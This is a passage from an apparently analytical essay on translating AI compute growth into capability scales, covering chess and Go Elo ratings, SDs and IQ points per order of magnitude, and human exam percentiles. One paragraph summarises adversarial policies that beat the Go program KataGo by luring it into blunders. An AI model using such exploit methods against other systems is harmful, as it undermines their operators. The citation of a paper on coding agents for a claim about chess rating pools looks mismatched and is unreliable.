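The test of Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, was much larger, with 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. Each program searched about 17.5 million positions per move. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which Hippke converts to a gap of 941 Elo points, plus or minus 63. In a separate test, Rebel searching 16 million positions per move was about as strong as Stockfish searching 20,000. At that level of play, the newer algorithms therefore reduced the number of positions needed by a factor of about 800.

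The improvements from Rebel to Stockfish were worth far more at a higher level. Rebel had a rating of 2,415 on its original hardware, with about 1/200 of the search. Hippke puts it at 2,689 on the modern machine, a gain of 274 points, or about 120 for each tenfold increase in search. At that rate, Rebel would need about eight more tenfold increases to make up the 941 points between it and Stockfish, and in practice it would need more because returns diminish. So the improvements multiply effective compute by 800 if Stockfish examines 20,000 positions, and by something like 100 million if it examines 17.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM also grew with scale.

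The second number is much less certain than the first because it relies on Rebel's rating from a 1996 list and Stockfish's from a modern one. If the two lists are misaligned by 200 points, Rebel's gain per order of magnitude could be from about 30 to 200 points.

Hippke's estimates also suggest how long good algorithms can lag behind hardware. A 1997 home PC could have run Stockfish 8 at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who lost that year to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. The programs available for PCs did not reach that level until around 2006.

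### The AlphaGo Zero training curve

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, is the best-known example of a program that got stronger through training compute. It started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a three-day training run and a 40-day run that used a network twice as deep. Two earlier DeepMind programs served as milestones: AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

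The table combines their results, two ratings that Redwood Research read off the published curve, and the longer run's milestones from Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*.

| Run | Training time | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | 3 hours | captures stones greedily, like a beginner |
| | 15 hours | about 2,400 |
| | 36 hours | passes AlphaGo Lee |
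| | 40 hours | about 4,000 |
| | 72 hours | beats AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 |
| 40 days | 3 days | about level with AlphaGo Lee (3,739) |
| | 21 days | about level with AlphaGo Master (4,858) |
| | 40 days | 5,185 |

Redwood Research places an Elo rating of 2,400 near the thousandth-best human and 4,000 somewhat above the best. The program gained those 1,600 points while its training time grew by a factor of 2.7. At face value, that is about 3,750 points per OOM, several times the highest rate in the chess tests.

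The rate overstates how much a developer would gain from ten times the compute, because both ratings come from the same run. A developer chooses the network size and training schedule to suit the end of the run. Someone with only 15 hours for training would have made other choices, probably including a smaller network, and would have ended up with a stronger program than AlphaGo Zero was at hour 15. The early rating therefore understates what 15 hours of training can achieve, which makes the rate too high.

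The larger network in the 40-day run took about three days to match AlphaGo Lee, while the smaller network in the shorter run passed it in 36 hours, but the larger network eventually reached a much higher rating. From day 3 to day 40, it gained roughly 1,300 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, about a third of the rate in the shorter run.

Redwood Research also mentions the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Developers lower it late in a run, which often produces a sudden improvement. This probably explains little of the jump between hours 15 and 40, because Silver and colleagues first lowered the rate after 400,000 of the 700,000 steps, or around hour 41 if the steps came at an even pace.

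A fair measure takes the best program at each compute budget from many separate runs. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did this for two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. The ratings of the best programs rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until they reached perfect play. Jones had found a similar line in the board game Hex, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that its slope stayed the same across board sizes. It also notes that a straight line in Elo is a power law in γ. Nobody has published an equivalent set of runs for full-sized Go at AlphaGo Zero's level, so the true gain per OOM of training compute there is unknown.

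AlphaGo Zero's strength also depended on search during play. When it played the network's highest-probability move without looking ahead, its Elo rating was 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185.

The formula that Silver and colleagues print can mislead anyone who checks these numbers, because it uses e where the standard formula has 10. They also equate a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, which is right for base 10. With e, it would be 62%.

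### Separate pools and self-play

Elo is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, so two groups of players share a scale only if enough of their members play one another. Top engines and top humans almost never play each other. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) makes this point about engine lists, ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, and matches against Stockfish at fixed settings. A rating of 1,800 can mean a different strength in each.

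Stockfish 17.1 is rated almost 3,800 on one list for fast games and about 3,600 on another for slower games. Against a human rated 2,850, those ratings imply expected score ratios of about 237 to one and 75 to one. The ratio of 84 to one for Stockfish 15 is at least as uncertain.

A program's rating can also be too high if it mostly plays earlier versions of itself. If each of ten successive versions scores 60% against the one before, each step is worth 70 points, so the last version should be 700 points above the original and score 98% against it. But versions of one program share many weaknesses, and a new one may win largely by exploiting faults in its predecessor that other opponents don't have. Silver and colleagues warn that this "self-play bias" would make AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. To counter it, they included the games against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan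 Hui, but AlphaGo Zero's rating is linked to those games only through several intermediate steps.

The chess tests with Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 are chains of this kind, so the rates in that table may be too high. Braun avoided the problem by rating the program against a different engine.

Strength isn't always transitive either. Under the Elo formula, if A is favored over B and B over C, then A must be favored over C by a larger margin. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, though it didn't play Go well in general. Human experts could learn to beat KataGo the same way. A single rating can't represent a player that beats the strongest opponent but loses to most other strong ones.

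### Draws and perfect play

Most games at the top level of chess are drawn, which compresses the ratings. In a match reported in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), a development version of Stockfish beat Stockfish 17 with 1,605 wins, 1,012 losses and 2,285 draws. Its 56% score is equivalent to a 42-point Elo lead. Counting only the decisive games, it won 1.59 games for each loss, equivalent to an 80-point lead.

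Engine testers also count game pairs, in which the two programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours to cancel out any advantage the opening gives one side. The new version won 4.2 pairs for each one it lost, which is equivalent to a lead of 250 Elo points if we ignore tied pairs. The same games thus give a lead of 42, 80 or 250 points.

Similar Elo gains can correspond to very different ratios of game pairs won to lost. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over its predecessor and won up to twelve pairs for each one lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points, but its ratio was only a little over three.

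Measured progress also depends on the choice of openings. According to a participant in *The Stockfish ELO problem*, Stockfish's progress is still clear on rating lists that use unusual openings but hard to see on lists that rely on normal ones. Unusual openings can favour one side enough to reduce draws.

Part of the diminishing returns to search comes from how draws are counted. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, engine testers compared versions of the chess program Gaviota, giving one twice as much search as the other. When they left out draws, the gain per doubling fell much less as play improved.

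The compression does reflect a real limit, though. If two players are both so good that neither can beat the other, extra skill does not improve their results in that game. In correspondence chess, where players use engines and have days for each move, the world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no decisive games, according to a post in *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess.

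Felten's post explains why Elo ratings must have a ceiling. Suppose a player errs on 1% of moves and a game lasts 50 moves. The player then makes about one error every two games, so at least half of the games are error-free. Against a perfect opponent, the player draws those games and at worst loses the rest, for a score of at least 25%. By the Elo formula, the perfect opponent is then at most about 200 points ahead. Princeton CITP cites research by Ken Regan that put perfect play near 3,600 and predicted that ratings would level off within a few years.

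That forecast was partly right. In 2023 the neural-network program Lc0 reached 3,610 on a long-running Swedish list, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), and engines have kept beating their predecessors since. But the gains have become hard to see in games that start from normal openings, as one would expect near a ceiling. According to an extrapolation in *Doubling of time control*, another forum thread, doubling an engine's time would add nothing to its rating at 3,700 to 3,800, where every game would be a draw.

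For AI in general, how much capability a compute multiple adds depends on how much room the task leaves above the best human. Chess leaves some room but not a lot. Go seems to leave more, at least if AlphaGo Zero's lead of about 1,400 Elo points over the program that beat Lee Sedol is roughly right.

### Handicaps

Players can also measure a gap by how large a handicap makes the game even. In chess, the stronger player starts without a piece, such as a knight, a rook or the queen. In Go, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game, and among amateurs, each stone makes up for a difference of about one rank.

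Handicaps are useful for measuring gaps so wide that normal games are one-sided. If Carlsen really gets one point in 85 games against an engine, a match of ordinary length would be too short to distinguish a ratio of 50 to one from 200 to one. With the right handicap, the score is close to even and each game is much more informative. The result is also more concrete than a rating, because it shows how large a disadvantage in resources greater skill can overcome.

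Until recently, engines were poor at playing with a handicap. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, the program on the Swedish list, trained special networks for games in which the engine starts without a piece such as a knight or the queen. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that these networks improved with more search only up to about 800 positions per move without the queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, they began to play like engines built for normal chess, which are weaker at handicap games.

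A likely reason is that deeper search assumes the opponent will reply better. Against perfect replies, every move loses for a player without a queen, so the search gives little preference to moves that would confuse a person. Under the old method, more compute past a certain point made the programs weaker against people. The paper's new search method, which models a more fallible opponent, moved that point and raised the programs' online ratings against people by 150 points.

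This also means that when a human with an extra queen beats ordinary Stockfish, another machine might still be able to win from the same position. Such a result gives only a lower bound on the handicap that machine skill can overcome.

Handicaps measure skill gaps in uneven steps. Chess has only a few handicaps, and the step from a knight to a queen is large. Go handicaps increase in smaller steps, one stone at a time, and the longer game gives the stronger player more time to recover. In both games, an extra piece or stone is worth more between strong players, who rarely waste an advantage, than between beginners. As players approach perfect play, the handicap one can give another shrinks towards zero, as do rating gaps.

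### Rating gaps as chances of winning

Despite these problems, the Elo scale is useful for direct competition because it turns a difference in ability into a chance of winning, which loss and benchmark indices can't do. If two AI systems compete for the same contract, or one attacks a network that the other defends, who wins will matter more to people than how many test questions each system could answer.

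However, the size of a rating gap depends on what counts as one game. If one side wins 64% of single games and there are no draws, it leads by 100 points. It then has about a 91% chance of winning most of the games in a 21-game match, so counting the whole match as one game would raise its lead to 400 points, even though the players' skills are the same. A small advantage can become nearly decisive in a long contest because it counts many times over. That may partly explain why ratings spread over a wider range in Go than in chess.

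To use Elo for cyberattacks or financial trading, a forecaster would have to specify what one contest is, how often neither side wins, and whether both sides start with equal resources. Much other work has no opponent. Even when two research groups race to find a treatment for a disease, a rating could give the odds that one of them finds it first, but not whether either will take two years or twenty.

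## Ranks, standard deviations and IQ points per tenfold compute

Even when work has no opponent, a forecaster can compare an AI system with the people who do the work, either by its rank among them or by its distance from their average in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of spread. If ability in a profession follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, someone 1 SD above the average is better than 84% of colleagues, and someone 2 SDs above is better than 98%. IQ scores are also based on SDs, since test designers set 15 points equal to 1 SD.

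Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research gives conversion rates for both the rank model and the SD model. In the rank model, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank within a profession 20-fold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. In the SD model, each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 SDs. In both models, the same increase also yields more copies and some extra speed. Greenblatt says the 1.2 is less precise than it sounds and means "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

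### A profession of two million people

Greenblatt's example is a profession with two million members, where the median member ranks 1,000,000th. Someone 1 standard deviation (SD) above the median ranks about 300,000th. The rank is about 50,000th at 2 SDs, 2,700th at 3 SDs and 63rd at 4 SDs. Someone at 5 SDs would be slightly better than the best person in the profession. Moving from the median to 1 SD improves a person's rank about threefold, while moving from 4 to 5 SDs improves it about 110-fold.

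The rank model applies only to roughly the top quarter of a profession, so the table starts with an AI that ranks 500,000th, or 0.67 SDs above the median. "Best of 23 Earths" means that 23 professions of this size would contain, on average, one person that good.

| OOMs gained | Rank model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000th | 500,000th |
| 1 | 25,000th | 61,000th |
| 2 | 1,250th | 2,100th |
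| 3 | 63rd | 19th |
| 4 | 3rd | best of 23 Earths |
| 5 | best of 6 Earths | best of 40,000 Earths |

The rank model predicts a better rank for the AI than the SD model does over the first two OOMs of compute, and a worse one after that. In the SD model, the first OOM improves the AI's rank 8-fold, the second 29-fold and the third 110-fold. Near the level of the best person in the profession, a gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank about 900-fold.

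The formulas make the reason clearer. Let p be the share of the profession that is better than the AI, and n the number of OOMs gained. In the rank model,

p = p₀ × 20^(−n),

so the logarithm of p falls by the same amount with each OOM. In the SD model, p is the share of a normal distribution that lies above z₀ + 1.2n, where z₀ is the AI's starting position in SDs. Far from the median this share shrinks roughly as

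e^(−(z₀ + 1.2n)²/2).

The exponent contains a square, so each OOM removes more of the remaining competition than the one before.

Greenblatt expects 6 OOMs in the first year after AI takes over a lab's research. Suppose the AI starts out as good as the 100th best person in a research field of two million. In the rank model, its rank improves by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, which makes it the best in the field across about 640,000 Earths. In the SD model, it goes from 3.9 SDs above the median to about 11, which makes it the best across roughly 3 × 10²¹ Earths.

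The rank model's result converts to only about 7 SDs above the median. So the same 6 OOMs of compute put the AI either 2 or 6 SDs above the best human, depending only on the assumed tail, meaning how quickly people become rarer as ability increases.

Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall because of Go. With 10²⁵ operations, a developer could probably make a Go program 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute above the best human. Under the rank model, such a program would only match the best player from somewhere between 8,000 and 26 billion Earths. Greenblatt thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, so 8,000 looks much too low. But Greenblatt suspects the rank model is more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has usually crossed that part of the range more slowly than the SD model predicts.

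There is also no strong reason to expect the tail to be exactly normal. An ability that is the sum of many small independent influences tends to be normally distributed. If the influences multiply instead, so that one weakness ruins the result, the distribution is closer to log-normal, with a longer tail of exceptional people. Greenblatt accepts that many other tails are possible.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams

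The main evidence for about 1 SD per OOM is historical. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the percentiles that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached on exams written for people. A percentile converts to SDs through the normal distribution: the 40th is 0.25 SDs below the average and the 83rd is 0.95 above, so going from one to the other is a gain of 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt used GPT-4's results without image input, because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images. These are the exams with exact percentiles for both models:

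| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| SAT math | 70th | 89th | 0.7 |
| SAT reading and writing | 87th | 93rd | 0.3 |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th | 0 |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.0 standard deviations (SDs), but individual gains range from 0 to 2.6. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). That gives 0.7 to 1.0 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt's model uses a slightly higher figure, 1.2, partly because comparisons of human brain size with IQ and the training curve of AlphaGo Zero suggest faster gains.

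The table leaves out exams with coarse grades, such as the Advanced Placement (AP) exams for high school students. The top AP grade is 5, which about 15% of test-takers get in biology. GPT-3.5 already had a 5 in art history, psychology and environmental science, so GPT-4 could not get a higher grade in those subjects, however much better it was.

The comparison group matters at least as much as the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced GPT-4's 90th-percentile result to a comparison with people who took the bar exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed it in July. Tech Brew (2024) reports that GPT-4 was at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays when compared with July test-takers. Changing the comparison group lowers GPT-4's overall position from 1.3 SDs above the average to 0.5, even though its answers are the same.

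A group with similar training has the opposite effect. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models with 1,255 trainee plastic surgeons on an exam in their specialty. GPT-3.5 scored 51%, which put it at the 3rd percentile, and GPT-4 scored 78%, which put it at the 97th. That is a gain of 3.8 SDs, more than three times the gain on the LSAT. The trainees had studied the same material and their scores were close together, so a gap of 27 percentage points covered nearly the whole group.

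This matters for Greenblatt's conversion, which measures SDs partly among everyone who takes an exam such as the SAT and then applies them within a profession. If people in a profession vary half as much as people in general, a gain of 1 SD in the general population is 2 SDs in the profession. Greenblatt thinks this error is small compared with the others, but judging by the surgery exam, it could be large.

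### o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests

Greenblatt's other evidence comes from the Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives participants an Elo-style rating. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes simulated contests with problems published after the models' training data ended. In these contests, o1-preview had a rating of 1,258 (62nd percentile), o1 had 1,673 (89th) and an early version of o3 had 2,724 (99.8th).

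o1 gained 0.9 SDs and o3 gained a further 1.7. In ranks, the share of people ahead of the AI fell from 38% to 11% with o1, a factor of 3.5, and then to 0.2% with o3, a factor of 55. The gains are less uneven in SDs than in ranks, which fits Greenblatt's remark that the SD model describes these systems better.

Greenblatt also found gains of about 1 SD per model on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong US high school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, with one attempt per problem, o1-preview solved 44.6% and o1 solved 74.4%. When OpenAI let o1 make 1,000 attempts per problem and chose among them with a scoring program, it solved 93%, which would place it among the top 500 students in the country. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how much inference compute the tester allows, whereas students get one attempt under exam conditions.

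Calculating SDs per OOM also requires the increase in compute. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt guesses that o1 used ten times as much as o1-preview. Both figures count only reinforcement learning, not pretraining. If OpenAI used as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, then o1's reinforcement learning used a tenth as much as its pretraining, and total compute grew from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute, or by 0.26 OOMs. A gain of 1.7 SDs from 0.26 OOMs is more than 6 SDs per OOM.

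Greenblatt answers this objection by arguing that o1 had far less reinforcement learning than was ideal for contests, so most of the gain came from adding more. He argues that scaling reinforcement learning and pretraining together would have given about the same gain per tenfold increase in compute. That is plausible for programming contests, but the figure is then a rate for only one type of training on one type of task.

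Here too, the problem is that percentiles depend on the comparison group. OpenAI also built o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for programming contests. With the same kind of strategy for choosing which programs to submit, it reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces but only the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best young programmers. Those percentiles are 2 SDs apart, the same gap that Greenblatt's model gives for 1.7 OOMs of compute.

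Even within Codeforces, a model's rating varies with the difficulty of the contest. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) split the contests by division and found that most models did best in the easier ones, where problems reward knowledge and routine logic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was rated 1,273 in Division 4, the easiest, and 805 in Division 1, the hardest. On OpenAI's conversion, those ratings are near the 62nd and 11th percentiles. The models were worse at finding the original observations that harder contests usually require.

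### Human percentiles in 2026

These models are now old, and newer ones have earned top scores on some of the same exams. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models on an LSAT published after their training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got all 77 questions right. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one. For comparison, the median student admitted to Harvard Law School scores 174 out of 180.

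Kimi got a perfect score, but on a larger set of 1,037 older questions it got 97.2% right and GPT-5 got 98.8%. A model with 97.2% accuracy has about an 11% chance of answering 77 questions without an error, and one with 98.8% has about a 40% chance. Differences between scores this high are mostly luck, and the exam couldn't measure how much better a model with ten times the effective compute of GPT-5 was.

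Results on law essays are much less impressive. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models and 42 students answered essay questions from the Thai bar exam. The students averaged 12.04 points out of 30, with an SD of 4.65. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, which is 1.7 SDs above the students' average and one point below the best student. Five of the eight models scored at or below the student median.

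GPT-4, by comparison, scored about average on the US bar essays. Nearly three years passed between the models, or about 4 OOMs at the growth rate of roughly 25 times a year worked out earlier, so a gain of 1.7 SDs would be only about 0.4 SDs per OOM. The exams, languages and comparison groups all differ, so this is weak evidence, but Greenblatt's rate would have put the newer models about 5 SDs above the average.

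Benchmarks can cover more kinds of work than one exam. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' capability scale, treating each group as another model. On technical and scientific benchmarks, average people score 0.55, educated people from outside the field 1.54, and domain experts 2.54. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on this version of the scale. Top performers, such as a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, score 4.53. Extrapolating from its data, the lab projects that AI will reach their level around October 2027.

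The lab had to remove eight of 38 benchmarks to get a sensible order. Those eight test things that are easy for most people but have been hard for models, such as visual puzzles. With them included, average people ranked above domain experts, partly because data were missing. The average people had mostly taken the easy tests and the experts the difficult ones, and most groups had only two to four scores in all. *Position* (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, the measurements of human performance used in such comparisons, and found shortcomings in how researchers collect and report them.

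No single percentile can describe the models' uneven abilities, and fitting four separate skills instead of one gives a better picture. By August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles they were probably above average people but below experts, although some versions of the fit put them below average people too.

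### Fifty IQ points per OOM

Comparing how people and models improve on individual tests gives a much higher conversion rate. Modern IQ tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index both use item response theory, which relies on S-shaped curves. For most IQ questions, a person's chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over a span of 25 to 70 IQ points, and 50 is a fair average.

On a typical AI benchmark, the best score takes between 6 and 24 months to go from 10% to 90%, or about a year on average. If effective compute grows by about one OOM a year, the benchmark's curve is one OOM wide. Setting the width of the human curve equal to the width of the AI curve gives

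50 IQ points ÷ 1 OOM = 50 IQ points per OOM,

with a stated range from 25 to 100. The argument also relies on the fact that IQ scores based on item response theory rise in a straight line with ordinary IQ scores between about 70 and 145. That supports using IQ as the human scale, but it says nothing about compute. The link to compute comes only from the AI benchmarks.

Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. If effective compute grows by 1.4 OOMs a year, as in the earlier table, the rate falls to 36 IQ points per OOM. Ho and colleagues' scale provides another check. An S-shaped curve with slope α rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/α units, or 0.88 units for a slope of 5. Llama models gained 0.39 units per OOM on this scale, so the rise takes 2.3 OOMs, and the same argument gives 22 IQ points per OOM. With a slope of 3, it gives 13.

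Critics object that the curves have this shape by design. Nobody publishes a benchmark that models have already mastered, and designers choose a difficulty that will keep their benchmarks useful for a while, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The reply is that the curves are symmetrical, with fairly similar widths, only when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On a linear axis they would be lopsided, with widths roughly proportional to compute.

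The reply is a decent reason for using a logarithmic axis, but it doesn't justify the figure of 50 IQ points per OOM. If a designer added some very easy and some very hard questions to a benchmark, so that its curve became two OOMs wide, the estimate would drop to 25 IQ points per OOM, although the models hadn't changed. The argument also compares a whole benchmark with a single IQ question, but a mixture of questions normally has a wider curve than each question in it.

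A better test would give people and models the same unpublished questions and measure how wide each question's curve is, in IQ points for people and in OOMs of compute for models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines item response theory with compute scaling laws, which could supply the AI half. The human half needs a large group of people with known IQ scores to answer questions that no model was trained on.

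### Why the IQ estimate is nearly three times as high

Fifty IQ points per OOM is 3.3 SDs, nearly three times Greenblatt's 1.2. Greenblatt's figure converts to 18 IQ points, which is below the range of 25 to 100. Over 6 OOMs, the 50-point rate adds 300 IQ points and Greenblatt's adds 108.

Part of the explanation is that Greenblatt uses scores on whole exams, while the IQ argument is meant to measure progress on one kind of question at a time. Suppose a test has equal numbers of verbal and spatial questions, and a model starts to do well on each kind when its ability on that kind passes 70 IQ points and masters it at 130. A model that is equally good at both and improves by 50 points per OOM would go from 70 to 130 in 1.2 OOMs. If another model improves at the same rate but its spatial ability is always 60 points behind its verbal ability, it starts to do well on verbal questions when its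 verbal ability passes 70, and masters the spatial ones only when its verbal ability reaches 190, 2.4 OOMs later. Its score on the whole test appears to rise half as fast, although both abilities still improve by 50 points per OOM.

AI scores on IQ tests are in line with Greenblatt's estimate. On TrackingAI's set of offline questions, the best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If compute grows by one OOM a year, that is 1.0 to 1.3 SDs per OOM. Supporters of the higher figure treat this as a lower bound because AI abilities are uneven.

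The offline questions matter because the public ones may be in models' training data. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. If memorised answers caused the whole gap, they raised the score by 1.3 SDs, more than Greenblatt's gain from a full OOM. OpenAI tried to control for this in GPT-4's exams by removing questions that had appeared in training and reporting the lower of the scores with and without them.

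Greenblatt assigns part of each OOM to speed and copies, but this explains little of the disagreement. If a lab put the whole OOM into skill, Greenblatt would expect a gain of perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs, while 50 IQ points is about 3.3 SDs in the general population. Measuring within professions widens the disagreement, because people in the same profession vary less and 50 points would therefore be more than 3.3 SDs.

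The lower rate seems better supported for predicting when AI will match people at a whole job, because a job needs the weak skills as well as the strong ones. It's less clear which rate applies after that. In the example of the verbal and spatial test, the model's weaker skill also rises by 50 points per OOM, and keeps rising at that rate after it passes the best human. If real models work like that, a rate measured while AI crosses the human range would underestimate how fast AI improves beyond that range.

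### Above the best human

Percentiles can't measure that part. The best of 42 students is about 2 SDs above the average, the best of 1,255 trainee surgeons about 3, and the best of two million people about 5. The best of all 8 billion people would be only about 6.3 SDs above the average, which is an IQ of 195. In practice, IQ tests stop being reliable at around 145, because too few people score higher to calibrate them. IQ is defined by rank among people, and an AI with an IQ of 400 would be far above the highest rank.

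"The best of many Earths" is meant to extend the scale, but nobody can hold a contest between Earths, and the idea probably fails even as a thought experiment. Greenblatt guesses that human variation stops at 7 to 9 SDs above the median because brains have physical limits. If so, even 3 × 10²¹ Earths would not contain anyone 11 SDs above the median. Greenblatt suggests reading the SDs as an extrapolation of whatever underlies human differences in ability, to levels no human could reach. That is coherent, but checking a forecast of "6 SDs above the best human" would then require some other measure.

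Greater ability also doesn't always produce much better results. In some jobs the best people achieve barely more than the good ones, and another 6 SDs of ability might add almost nothing. In AI research, Greenblatt thinks the best scientists at a company get far more out of the same computing budget than the median one, so returns to ability probably don't stop right at the best human. We can only guess how far they continue, because 6 SDs is more than the distance from the median to the best of two million people.

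Redwood Research also describes a way to forecast without converting compute into SDs. Suppose AI takes two years to get from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best few researchers, and full automation then produces five years of ordinary progress in one year. At two years per gap, the AI would gain another 2.5 gaps in that year. If the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and the best few are 4.5 above, one gap is 3 SDs and the total gain is 7.5, close to the 7.2 from the compute calculation. The inputs are hypothetical, so the agreement isn't evidence for either number.

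The advantage is that a lab could state the gap in terms of something it can observe, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher makes with a fixed amount of compute. The lab would still need to correct for the speedup AI had already given research during the two years, or it would count that speedup twice.

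## How wide the human range is when measured in compute

The conversion rates for SDs and IQ points also imply how much compute the human range spans. The best of two million people in a profession is about 5 SDs above the median. Covering that distance takes about 4 OOMs of effective compute at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, or 1.5 OOMs at 50 IQ points per OOM. If effective compute grows by 1.4 OOMs a year, AI would go from matching the median to matching the best in three years at Greenblatt's rate and in about one year at the higher rate. Three years would give employers time to get used to AI systems that are better than most of their staff but worse than their best, while one year would give them much less.

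### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* makes the best-known case for a narrow range. He drew a line with a mouse, a chimp, a village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and left the long stretch to the right for minds far beyond any human. Distance on the line represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, differ only by what he calls "engine tweaks", and would be indistinguishable to a chimp. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

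The diagram has no dates, but many readers drew a forecast from it. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that, on this reading, an AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030 might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

The research group AI Impacts takes the opposite view in *The range of human intelligence*, arguing that the human range is wide compared with everything below it. It compares performance rather than brain design. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Shockley found in 1957 that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, even though all of them were good enough to have jobs there.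 AI Impacts accepts that training could account for much of this variation.

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* attributes more of the variation to training. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for hours a day since he was five, so much of his lead over a casual player comes from practice, and people's ability to learn may vary far less than their competence. That may well be right, but a compute multiple has to match the gap in competence, because training compute includes the compute used for practice. AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000.

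Even if brains are as alike as Yudkowsky thinks, AI won't necessarily cross the human range quickly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon to fix, because nearly all the design work is already in it. An inventor whose homemade car has just reached the same slow speed would need much longer to turn it into a rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations could make people with the same brain design differ a lot in ability, whether or not it is easy to design something better. But if mutations alone can produce a wide range, then a wide range is also poor evidence that AI will cross it slowly.

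The relative size of the gaps between species also depends on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. Alexander tried the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The difference between chimps and humans is 5, compared with only 2 between mice and chimps, but the chimp's score is five times the mouse's, while the human's is only three times the chimp's.

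### How long AI took to cross the range

AI Impacts looked for quick crossings in the history of AI and mostly found slow ones:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | best player, 2006 | 49 |
| Checkers | beginner, about 1956 | close to the best player, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | best player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | high professional, about 2019 | 21 |
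| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | just below expert | expert | about 10 |
| Image recognition | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| Jeopardy | lower champion level | above world champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 |

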